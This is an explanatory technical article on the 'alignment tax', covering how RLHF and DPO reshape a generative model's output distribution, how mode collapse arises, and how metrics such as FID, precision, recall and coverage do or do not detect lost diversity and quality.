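# Measuring what a generative model loses when it is aligned

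## What can a generative model lose when it is aligned?

A generative model, such as a chatbot or a text-to-image system, is a program that produces new text, images or other data after training on a large collection of examples. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs, and the user receives one draw from it. Alignment is further training that brings the outputs closer to what people want, for example by making them more helpful, better looking or less dangerous. Because the probabilities always sum to one, alignment cannot make some outputs more likely without making others less likely. Ideally only unwanted outputs become less likely, but sometimes good ones do too. The alignment tax is whatever the model does worse as a result of alignment.

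Here, the base model is the model before the alignment step under study, whether it was only pretrained or had already received some tuning. The aligned model is the same model after that step.

### How alignment moves probability

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's comparisons of different answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined the two to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, was trained to predict which response they would prefer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm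 then adjusted the language model so that the reward model scored its responses higher.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the base model. Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. To fine-tune one on a reward, developers use a separate network to score each finished picture for its appeal or its match to the prompt, then adjust the steps to raise the scores.

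In its usual form RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $R(y)$ the reward for an output $y$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y))$ over the outputs of $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of moving away. The distribution that maximises this objective has a simple form:

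$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. We can check the solution by solving it for $R(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the KL penalty depends on $\pi$, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. DPO starts from the same formula, so its ideal result is the same.

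Suppose a chatbot has to write a birthday message, and the base model produces a joke 50% of the time, a poem 30% and an insult 20%. Annotators like jokes and poems equally and dislike insults. The calculation below uses $\beta = 0.5$.

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward/β) | Aligned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.5 | 1 | 3.69 | 0.60 |
| Poem | 0.3 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.36 |
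| Insult | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The training was meant to remove the insult. The ratio of jokes to poems is still 5 to 3, so it is hard to say that the model has lost anything.

### Why the best solution can be a narrow one

Now suppose the reward model scores the poem at 0.9 and the joke still at 1. In the solution, the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities is their base ratio multiplied by $\exp(\Delta R/\beta)$, where $\Delta R$ is the gap between their rewards. At $\beta = 0.5$, the gap of 0.1 shifts the ratio of jokes to poems from 5:3 to about 2:1. At $\beta = 0.01$, it multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so only about one message in 37,000 is a poem, even though the annotators only slightly preferred jokes.

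GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, build their argument on this ratio. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a commonly used value, the factor for the same gap of 0.1 is a number with 44 digits. Mode collapse, the concentration of the outputs on a few of the kinds that the model could produce before, therefore needs no bug, bad data or shortage of computing power. A weak penalty and slightly uneven rewards already define a target with nearly all its probability in one place, and an optimiser that reaches the target has done its job. Some researchers had hoped to prevent collapse by reversing the direction of the KL penalty, measuring from the base model to the aligned one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that either direction can have a broad or a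 narrow optimum, depending mostly on $\beta$ and on the scale of the rewards. (A value of $\beta$ means nothing without that scale: doubling every reward has the same effect on the solution above as halving $\beta$.)

Another difficulty is that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the base model. In training on mathematics problems, every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If the base model uses an unusual correct method a thousand times less often than the textbook method, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every $\beta$. Strictly speaking, this is a failure to gain diversity rather than a loss relative to the base model.

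Real training runs do worse than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Unless the base model hardly ever wrote a 2, some of this collapse must have come from the path that training took, not from the formula's solution. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) make the same distinction in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They say that methods that learn from the model's own samples tend to concentrate on fewer outputs during optimisation, even where the ideal solution would preserve the ratios. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes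 the pressure to collapse to the expected reward itself, with the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Without any counterweight, maximising the reward unavoidably turns the language model into a degenerate distribution, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

An aligned model can lose outputs in practice even if their probabilities never reach zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, every output with some probability in the base model keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the remaining probability could be as small as one in $10^{43}$. Every diversity metric uses a finite sample, usually of a few thousand outputs or fewer, and an output that rare will almost certainly not appear in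 it.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that shows how much depends on the rewards. They pick one good output as an anchor and give every other good output a bonus of $\beta$ times the log of how many times rarer it is than the anchor in the base model. In the birthday example, with both messages at reward 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the bonus raises the poem's reward to about 1.26. The resulting aligned model gives jokes and poems a probability of 0.49 each, a more even split than in the base model.

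### What can go missing

Diversity, meaning how much of the range of possible outputs the model produces, is the easiest loss to see in the formula. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted the questions on which all ten answers fell into one group. The share was 1.0% for the pretrained model and 28.5% for the version tuned to follow instructions. The share varies a great deal with the training recipe, and was 0.5% for Tulu-3, an open model whose training also included DPO. Repetition is no loss when a question has only one right answer, but it is when the task is to write a short story.

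Alignment can also reduce a model's knowledge and skill. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked a small language model, OpenLLaMA-3B, through training on human preferences. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. Such losses can be so uneven that an average over two tasks describes neither. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a variant of DPO kept a 4-billion-parameter model within five percentage points of its earlier score on extracting information but severely damaged its performance on a routing task.

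A model can also lose calibrated uncertainty, though this loss is less visible. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) count this property as part of honesty in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A common way to estimate how sure a language model is of an answer is to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. If alignment has made all the answers the same, right or wrong, comparing them doesn't show how sure the model is.

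Alignment can narrow the range of human views in a model's outputs even when the reward model describes everyone's preferences accurately. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model so that the difference between two rewards equals the log of the odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer an essay in favour of a longer school year and 40% prefer one against it. The reward gap is then $\log 1.5$, about 0.41. If the base model writes both essays equally often, the solution at $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 60:40 split. At $\beta = 0.1$ the split becomes 98:2, so the essay that 40% of annotators prefer almost disappears from the outputs. Such disagreement is common. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and a single person judged most of the comparisons.

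### Drift, loss and the choice of reference

Drift is any distance between the outputs of the aligned model and those of the base model, harmful or not. In the original birthday example, the KL divergence between the two is about 0.12 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and all of it comes from suppressing the insult. If the 20% had instead been friendly messages in Welsh, which the annotators marked down because they could not read them, the probabilities and the drift would be the same, but the model would have lost a language. A calculation based only on the two distributions cannot distinguish these cases, so someone also has to judge which outputs were worth having.

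Limiting drift does not reliably limit what a model loses, either. When Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had made their model worse at two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD and DROP, they tried a larger $\beta$, which penalizes drift more heavily. The reward fell considerably, and the two scores never fully recovered. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the training worked much better and lowered the reward only slightly, though the final model still did worse than GPT-3 on both benchmarks and on translation.

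What counts as a loss also depends on the reference set, the samples with which a metric compares the model's outputs. If these samples come from the base model, the comparison registers every change, including the disappearance of the insults. Real data, here a collection of actual birthday cards, has the advantage that no model produced it. But real cards contain plenty of insults, so successful alignment looks like a defect. A third option is an intended target, such as half jokes, half poems and no insults. The aligned model is closer to this target than the base model was, so alignment counts as an improvement. However, someone has to write the target down and defend it.

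Even "compared with the base model" can be ambiguous, because alignment usually happens in stages. Ouyang and colleagues calculated their KL penalty relative to the supervised fine-tuned model but reported benchmark losses relative to the original GPT-3. Lin and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model as the starting point for both, so their figures exclude any loss from instruction tuning itself.

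### The phrase "alignment tax"

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is as competent as possible. In the first measurements, which involved no reinforcement learning, Askell and colleagues put 14 sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant in front of each model's input and tested the model with and without them. With the conversations, small models wrote worse Python code but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code, which is why the heading in the paper reads "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

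Ouyang and colleagues then applied the phrase "alignment tax" to the drop in benchmark scores during RLHF, and argued that a high tax gives people an incentive to use unaligned models. Lin and colleagues treated the tax as forgetting. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, separated lower performance, the expense of developing the aligned model, and the delay before its release. Leike also proposed expressing lost performance as the extra computation the aligned model needs to regain the old score. If it must always answer twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. Leike's example from image generation is DALL·E 2, whose cautious safety measures made some legitimate uses harder.

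The term "alignment tax" has since taken on several meanings, so two papers that report one may have measured different things. Liu uses it for the sameness of the answers. In *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) it is the side effect that training a model towards one value has on its other values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reserves the term for abilities that the model still has and that a better prompt can bring back, as opposed to forgotten ones, which is close to the reverse of Lin and colleagues' usage. Papers also disagree on whether the tax is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that safety training will "inevitably" impose a "safety tax". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the tax as a family of separate trade-offs that researchers should measure together with the gains, and the bonuses in Askell and colleagues'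 coding tests support that view.

### Encoders and feature space

Most of the measures need a distance between two images or two texts, and the raw data give a poor one. Moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes almost every number in the file but nothing that a viewer cares about. "The film was dull" and "I found the movie boring" mean nearly the same thing but share no pair of adjacent words. Researchers therefore pass each item through an encoder, a separate pretrained network that turns it into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The space of these vectors is called the feature space, and a good encoder places items that people consider similar close together in it. The metric uses only the vectors, so it cannot measure any difference that the encoder discards.

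The choice of encoder can change a result substantially. Liu grouped the same sets of ten TruthfulQA answers by overlap of word pairs and by closeness in a feature space. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions with the first method and 79% with the second. With the similarity threshold held at 0.85, one encoder gave 78% and another 92%, since a similarity of 0.85 does not mean the same thing in two different spaces. All of these figures indicate heavy repetition, but a gap between 40% in one paper and 92% in another may come only from how similarity was measured, rather than from the models.

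The same training can raise one measure of diversity and lower another. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a common reinforcement-learning method and scored its answers to creative prompts before and after. Diversity of short word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497, but diversity in a feature space meant to capture meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of functionally distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error.

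## What does a change in FID after alignment mean?

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), the standard measure for image generators, is a single number for how much a set of generated images differs from a reference set. Researchers usually take a lower FID to mean a better generator. Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for models meant only to imitate a collection of images. Aligned models have a different purpose, so their FID can change for reasons other than damage.

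### From two sets of images to one number

The software first passes every image in both sets through an encoder. The usual one is Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection. It turns each image into 2,048 numbers. For each set, the software then computes the mean of these vectors and their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Finally, it treats each set as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and covariance, and calculates the squared Fréchet distance between the two:

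$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g\Sigma_r}$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix, $r$ the reference set and $g$ the generated set. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The square root is a matrix square root. The first term measures how far the average has moved, and the three traces together measure how much the spread has changed. With a single feature, whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, the formula becomes:

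$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

The same FID can result whether alignment reduces a model's diversity, leaves it unchanged or increases it. For example, the reference set might be the base model's own outputs, which follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If alignment halves the standard deviation and leaves the mean alone, the FID is $(1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$. If it instead moves the mean by 0.5 and leaves the standard deviation alone, the FID is also 0.25, although the model is as diverse as before. The FID is 0.25 again if the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation grows to 1.5, which makes the model more diverse.

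A model can also change drastically while the FID stays near zero. Suppose the aligned model's outputs form two narrow peaks at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Together, the peaks have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.005, so the FID is about 0.000025. But about 71% of the base model's outputs lie in regions that the aligned model almost never reaches.

FID can also stay low when an aligned model repeats itself on each prompt, because evaluators usually generate one image for each of many thousands of captions and pool the results. Suppose that 90% of a feature's variance comes from differences between prompts and 10% from differences between images for the same prompt. If the aligned model always returns the average value for its prompt, a user who repeats a prompt will see no variation in that feature. Yet the pooled standard deviation only falls from 1 to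 0.95, and the FID is 0.003.

In real feature spaces, shifts and changes of spread happen together, in different directions. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from separate directions that add up to the total. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, with COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and got an FID of 14.6. One direction, running from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject, accounted for 24% of the FID, and the generated images were closer to the single-subject end than the photographs were. Along the second direction, a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the averages matched, but the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. This loss of diversity made up just 3.8% of the FID.

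Lee and Kim's work on proteins shows that when a generator collapses, its Fréchet distance can be high mostly for another reason. They used Protein FID, which replaces Inception with a protein encoder and is meant to detect generators that produce only a narrow range of easily folded structures. They applied it to the generator La-Proteina, where 58% of samples contained no beta sheets, one of the main building blocks of proteins. The direction that separates beta sheets from alpha helices, the other main building block, accounted for only 5.5% of the distance. About two thirds came from a direction that they associate with overly regular structures.

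### Sample size and image resizing

FID is biased upwards in small samples. With one feature, the average over $n$ images differs from the model's true mean by a random amount whose expected square is $\sigma^2/n$. The formula squares the difference, so these errors add to the result, and even two sets of images from the same model have an FID above zero. The bias is much larger with 2,048 features, because the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate.

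In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that in the worst case the bias grows as $d^2/n$ for $d$ features and $n$ images. In one simulation they used 5,000 features, 100,000 samples and two Gaussians whose true distance was 5. The ordinary estimate averaged 37.9, with a standard deviation of 0.014 between repeated runs, so error bars from those runs would not have revealed the bias.

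A common correction is the extrapolated FID, $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$, which Chong and Forsyth proposed in 2020. It relies on most of the bias shrinking in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images. In the simplest version, the evaluator splits $N$ images into sets of $N/3$ and $2N/3$, calculates the FID of each, doubles the value from the larger set and subtracts the value from the smaller one. Suppose the true FID is 10 and the bias is $60{,}000/n$. With 60,000 images, the smaller set gives 13 and the larger gives 11.5, so the corrected estimate is $2 \times 11.5 - 13 = 10$.

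The method leaves the part of the bias that shrinks as $1/n^2$ or faster. In a deliberately hard simulation by Chen and colleagues, this extrapolation gave −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance, while their estimator gave 4.9. On seven real ImageNet generators, the extrapolated FID and their estimator agreed closely at large sample sizes, while the ordinary FID was still noticeably too high in some settings with 300,000 images. Chen and colleagues also developed an extrapolation that removes the $1/n^2$ term, and with 10,000 images it was about as accurate as $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ with 50,000.

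Using the same number of images before and after alignment reduces the bias in the comparison but doesn't remove it. In the one-feature case, the error from estimating the mean is $\sigma^2/n$, so a model that has narrowed has a smaller upward error than its base, which gives it a slight advantage in the comparison.

Image resizing is another source of error. Inception takes small images of a fixed size, so software has to shrink most outputs first. If it skips pixels without smoothing the image, fine textures turn into jagged patterns and the features change. Gaurav Parmar and colleagues wrote a program called clean-FID to standardise this step. Versions of Inception also differ. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) uses one version for its ImageNet results and another for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, and each version has its own stored reference statistics. A base model's FID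 from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with an aligned model's FID from another to measure the effect of alignment.

### The human study that discredited Inception features

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID with human judgment in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models across four datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, portraits and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. For each response, a participant judged whether one image, either generated or from the training data, was real or fake. The study measured realism by the human error rate, the share of images that participants classified wrongly.

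Diffusion models had the highest error rate on three of the four datasets and did about as well as the other leading types on portraits. But FID often ranked them below generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator trained against a network that detects fakes. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human results. One possible reason is that, in heat maps of the portraits, the regions that most influenced the FID were typically not part of the person's face.

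When Stein and colleagues replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without category labels, the Fréchet distance matched human judgment much better. They also checked whether the diffusion models had gained realism by giving up diversity, which people judging one image at a time cannot notice. This did not explain the mismatch between FID and human judgment. For example, GigaGAN's diversity within each ImageNet category was further from the training data's than that of most diffusion models, yet GigaGAN had the better FID.

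The study is less informative about alignment because participants judged how realistic images were, not which they liked, and each model was trained on a single dataset without any preference tuning. The DINOv2 distance also gives more weight to fidelity (how closely individual images resemble real ones) than to diversity. Stein and colleagues ran one diffusion model, DiT, with strong guidance, a setting that pushes each image harder towards its label. The images in each category became visibly less varied, which can also happen with alignment. The DINOv2 distance got worse, as it should, but still ranked among the very good ones.

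Stein and colleagues called for replacing Inception completely, but later papers have tended to add DINOv2 alongside it. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports the DINOv2 distance beside FID, and *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* uses it as a check. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) bases nearly all its feature metrics on DINOv2 but keeps the Inception version because it is still the standard. *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large image collection, also uses the DINOv2 distance, by default with the ViT-L/14 version of the encoder. Some developers now train generators to reduce a Fréchet distance directly, as in *AdvFD* (2026), so that distance is no longer an independent test of those generators.

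DINOv2 also comes in several configurations. *GPIC* compares eight, which differ in size and in a design feature called registers, and finds that the scale of the distance changes with the configuration. The ranking of five generators mostly stayed the same, with an average correlation of 0.85 between configurations. Anyone who reports a DINOv2 distance before and after alignment needs to use the same configuration for both models and name it exactly.

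### The reference photographs matter too

FID depends on the reference set even with a better encoder. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 15 to 50 denoising steps and measured FID against six datasets. More steps generally improved the images, according to the reward model from *ImageReward* (2023). As the images improved, FID fell on the two face datasets but rose on the three datasets of varied photographs.

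To find out what FID varied with, they also measured precision (the share of generated images that fall near real ones) and recall (the share of real images that fall near generated ones). The table gives $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in FID explained by a straight-line fit to each measure.

| Reference set | Contents | R² with precision | R² with recall | FID as images improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
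| FFHQ | Faces | 0.989 | 0.672 | Fell |
| CelebA-HQ | Celebrity faces | 0.951 | 0.001 | Fell |
| MJHQ-30K | Images from Midjourney, a commercial generator | 0.734 | 0.025 | In between |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories | 0.690 | 0.949 | Rose |
| Flickr30K | Captioned photographs | 0.314 | 0.850 | Rose |
| COCO | Captioned photographs | 0.676 | 0.833 | Rose |

FID followed precision more closely on the faces, which are concentrated in a small part of feature space, and recall on the dispersed collections. Lee and Pak measured concentration by the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour, and this explained 71% of the differences in how FID responded to the number of steps. With DINOv2 features it explained 83%, so the effect does not come from Inception's known faults. KID, a kernel-based distance, gave a similar result.

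The evidence comes from one generator and six datasets, and Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may simply be better at some of these subjects than others. MJHQ-30K also fits the pattern badly. It is more dispersed than COCO by the nearest-neighbour measure, but FID measured against it followed precision. The style of the reference images may matter as well as their geometry.

Lee and Kim later found that two thirds of the rise in FID on COCO lay along the direction from cluttered scenes to single subjects. With more steps, the pictures became simpler on average. This is mostly a shift of the mean, so even where FID follows recall, a rise in FID does not have to come from a narrower spread.

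Lee and Pak recommend concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, which suit people who want FID to follow the quality of individual images. Someone looking for lost diversity after alignment would want a dispersed set, even though FID on it can get worse as individual images improve.

### Comparing an aligned model with real photographs

Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of conflict in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, where they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four preference-training methods to follow prompts more closely. They created the preference pairs automatically, by contrasting images for full prompts with images for prompts missing 40–70% of their words. The score on GenEval, an automatic test of whether images match their prompts, rose from 0.42 to between 0.48 and 0.50, but FID against COCO worsened from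 13.05 to between 16.39 and 18.28.

Kim and colleagues attribute part of the increase to their training prompts, which came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts quite unlike COCO captions. As a check, they compared images generated from DiffusionDB prompts with the COCO photographs and got an FID of 64.06. So a change of subject matter can move FID by 51 points, about ten times as much as the worst of the four tuning methods did. But the main test used COCO captions for both the base and tuned models, so this check can't separate how much of the three-to-five-point rise came from the training prompts and how much from worse images. Their human study can't separate them either, because its 15 participants compared two tuned versions of another model with each other and not with the base.

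Earlier papers report direct disagreements between FID and human judgment. *SDXL* (2023), which introduced a successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, found that the new model had a worse FID on COCO than two predecessors, although human evaluators clearly preferred its images. In *ImageReward*, the researchers themselves ranked the images of six text-to-image models, and FID did not reproduce their ranking. *Human Preference Score* (2023) comes closer to a controlled test. It measured FID against real images for 10,000 images that users had preferred and 10,000 that they had passed over, and found no significant difference between the two sets.

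These results are good evidence that FID against photographs does not measure human preference. But none of them compares one model before and after alignment, so they don't establish that a rise in FID after tuning is harmless, and sometimes it may not be. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), an early experiment with preference tuning, the images matched their prompts better, but some were oversaturated and unlike photographs, and human raters found a slight loss of image fidelity. Tastes also change. According to *Fine-T2I* (2026), people now prefer photorealistic images, so a less photographic style that pleased annotators a few years ago might count as damage today.

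A rise in FID against photographs is evidence only that the outputs have become less like those photographs in the mean or covariance of one encoder's features. This is a loss if the model is meant to reproduce such images, for example to provide extra training data for a medical classifier. For a general image generator, the same rise could mean that users got the brighter, simpler pictures they asked for. A fall in FID doesn't show that the model lost nothing, because higher fidelity can lower FID even as diversity shrinks.

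### Comparing an aligned model with its base model

Measuring drift requires a reference set of the base model's outputs, preferably for the same prompts. Comparing each model's distance to photographs is not enough, because two models can be equally far from the photographs and still far from each other. In the one-feature example, if the photographs have mean 0, the base model 0.5 and the aligned model −0.5, all with the same spread, then each model has an FID of 0.25 against the photographs, but the FID between the models is 1.

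The COCO FID figures from Kim and colleagues don't show which method drifted least, although they describe the method with the smallest rise in FID that way. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. Given the values 13.05 and 16.39, the FID between the base and tuned models must therefore lie between about 0.2 and 59, which is too wide a range to rank the methods by drift.

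*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) treats FID as a measure of "prior preservation" and reports a separate diversity score based on the average distance between generated images. It plots the reward against each measure at different alignment strengths, so a reader can see how much prior preservation or diversity is lost for each gain in reward. The name "prior preservation" fits best when the reference images come from the base model. If the reference images were photographs, FID would also fall if tuning moved the model away from its base and towards the photographs.

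Because of the sample-size bias, the FID between two sets of images from the same model is not zero. Evaluators can measure this baseline by generating two sets from the base model with different random seeds, each at the planned sample size, and calculating the FID between them. An FID between the base and aligned models that is clearly above this baseline shows that the model has changed but, like any measure of drift, does not show whether the change was a loss.

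An FID close to the baseline is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model can still produce nearly the same picture every time it is given a particular prompt. Calculating a separate FID for every prompt would address this in principle, but estimating 2,048 means and a full covariance matrix would take thousands of images per prompt. The decomposition by Lee and Kim takes less computation because it reuses the means and covariances that FID already requires. With the base model's outputs as the reference, it could distinguish directions in which the pooled images vary less from those in which only their mean has shifted.

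## Can precision, recall and coverage separate lost diversity from lost quality?

FID combines fidelity and diversity in one number. To measure them separately, researchers use precision, the share of generated samples near reference samples, and recall, the share of reference samples near generated ones. A model that draws only one face, but draws it well, has high precision and low recall. The reverse is true of a model that draws every kind of face along with many unrealistic ones. Most problems with these metrics come from defining "near".

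### Balls around samples

The usual version is improved precision and recall, which Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2019. Each sample gets a ball in feature space that reaches as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set, so the balls are small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse. For reference samples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with ball radii $r_i$, and generated samples $y_1,\dots,y_M$ with ball radii $s_j$, the formulas are:

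$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\,\#\{j : \|y_j-x_i\|\le r_i \text{ for some } i\}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : \|x_i-y_j\|\le s_j \text{ for some } j\}$$

The sign # means "the number of". Precision uses the balls around reference samples, and recall uses those around generated samples.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed replacing the pair with density and coverage, which both use only the reference balls. Density counts how many reference balls each generated sample lies in, averages the counts and divides by $k$. Coverage is the share of reference samples that have at least one generated sample in their ball:

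$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\#\{i : \|y_j-x_i\|\le r_i\}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : \|y_j-x_i\|\le r_i \text{ for some } j\}$$

Suppose there is one feature and $k=1$. The reference samples are at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the model generates 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, so it misses the upper group. Every reference ball has a radius of 1. Each generated sample lies in two of these balls, so precision is 1 and density is 2. The balls around 0, 1 and 2 contain generated samples, so coverage is 3/6. The generated samples are closer together, so their balls have a radius of only 0.3. Only the reference sample at 1 lies inside one of them, so recall is 1/6.

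Now the model produces one more sample, a useless one at 30.

| Measure | Four generated samples | With the outlier at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 4/5 |
| Recall | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Density | 2 | 1.6 |
| Coverage | 3/6 | 3/6 |

The outlier at 30 has its nearest generated neighbour at 1.5, so its ball has a radius of 28.5 and contains the reference samples at 2, 10, 11 and 12. Recall rises from 1/6 to 5/6, although the model still produces nothing near the upper group. Coverage doesn't change, because the reference balls don't depend on the generated samples and none of them contains 30.

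The effect also occurs with real images, though it is smaller. Naeem and colleagues ranked images from StyleGAN, a GAN, by their distance to other generated images and set aside the most isolated ones, which tended to be distorted. Adding back one of these for every ten ordinary images raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. Recall could therefore make an aligned model that occasionally produces a broken picture appear more diverse than it is.

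### The score of a model that has not changed

Precision and recall can be well below 1 even when two sets of samples come from the same distribution. With two sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, Naeem and colleagues got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, while density and coverage were close to 1, at 1.06 and 0.97. The expected recall has no simple formula and varies with the kind of data.

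For coverage there is an exact formula, which holds for any continuous distribution and any number of features. Take one reference sample and rank all the other samples, reference and generated, by their distance from it. Its ball contains no generated sample only if the $k$ nearest are all reference samples. When both sets come from the same distribution, every ordering is equally likely, so counting the orderings gives:

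$$\text{expected coverage} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{N-i}{N+M-i}$$

For large sets of equal size, the expected coverage of a perfect model is close to $1-1/2^k$. Naeem and colleagues recommend 10,000 samples in each set and $k=5$, which gives 0.969. With only 1,000 generated samples and 10,000 reference samples, the expected coverage falls to 0.38, so a coverage score is hard to interpret without both sample sizes.

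The same reasoning shows that coverage can fall only modestly when a model makes some outputs much rarer. In a region where the model's density is $r$ times that of the reference set, the expected coverage is about $1-1/(1+r)^k$ in large samples of equal size. Suppose that half of a base model's birthday messages are jokes and half are poems, and that after alignment 90% are jokes, with no change in the variety within either kind. Then $r$ is 1.8 for jokes and 0.2 for poems. With $k=5$, coverage falls from 0.97 to 0.80, although the share of poems has fallen by four fifths.

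Recall is even less sensitive to this kind of change. Naeem and colleagues started with ten equally common clusters of points and gradually moved the generated samples into one of them. Recall did not fall until about 90% of the samples were in that cluster, whereas coverage fell gradually. They saw the same pattern with images of handwritten digits. This happens because generated samples lie further apart as they become rarer in a cluster, so the balls around them grow and still contain the reference samples.

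### How the metrics did on simple tests

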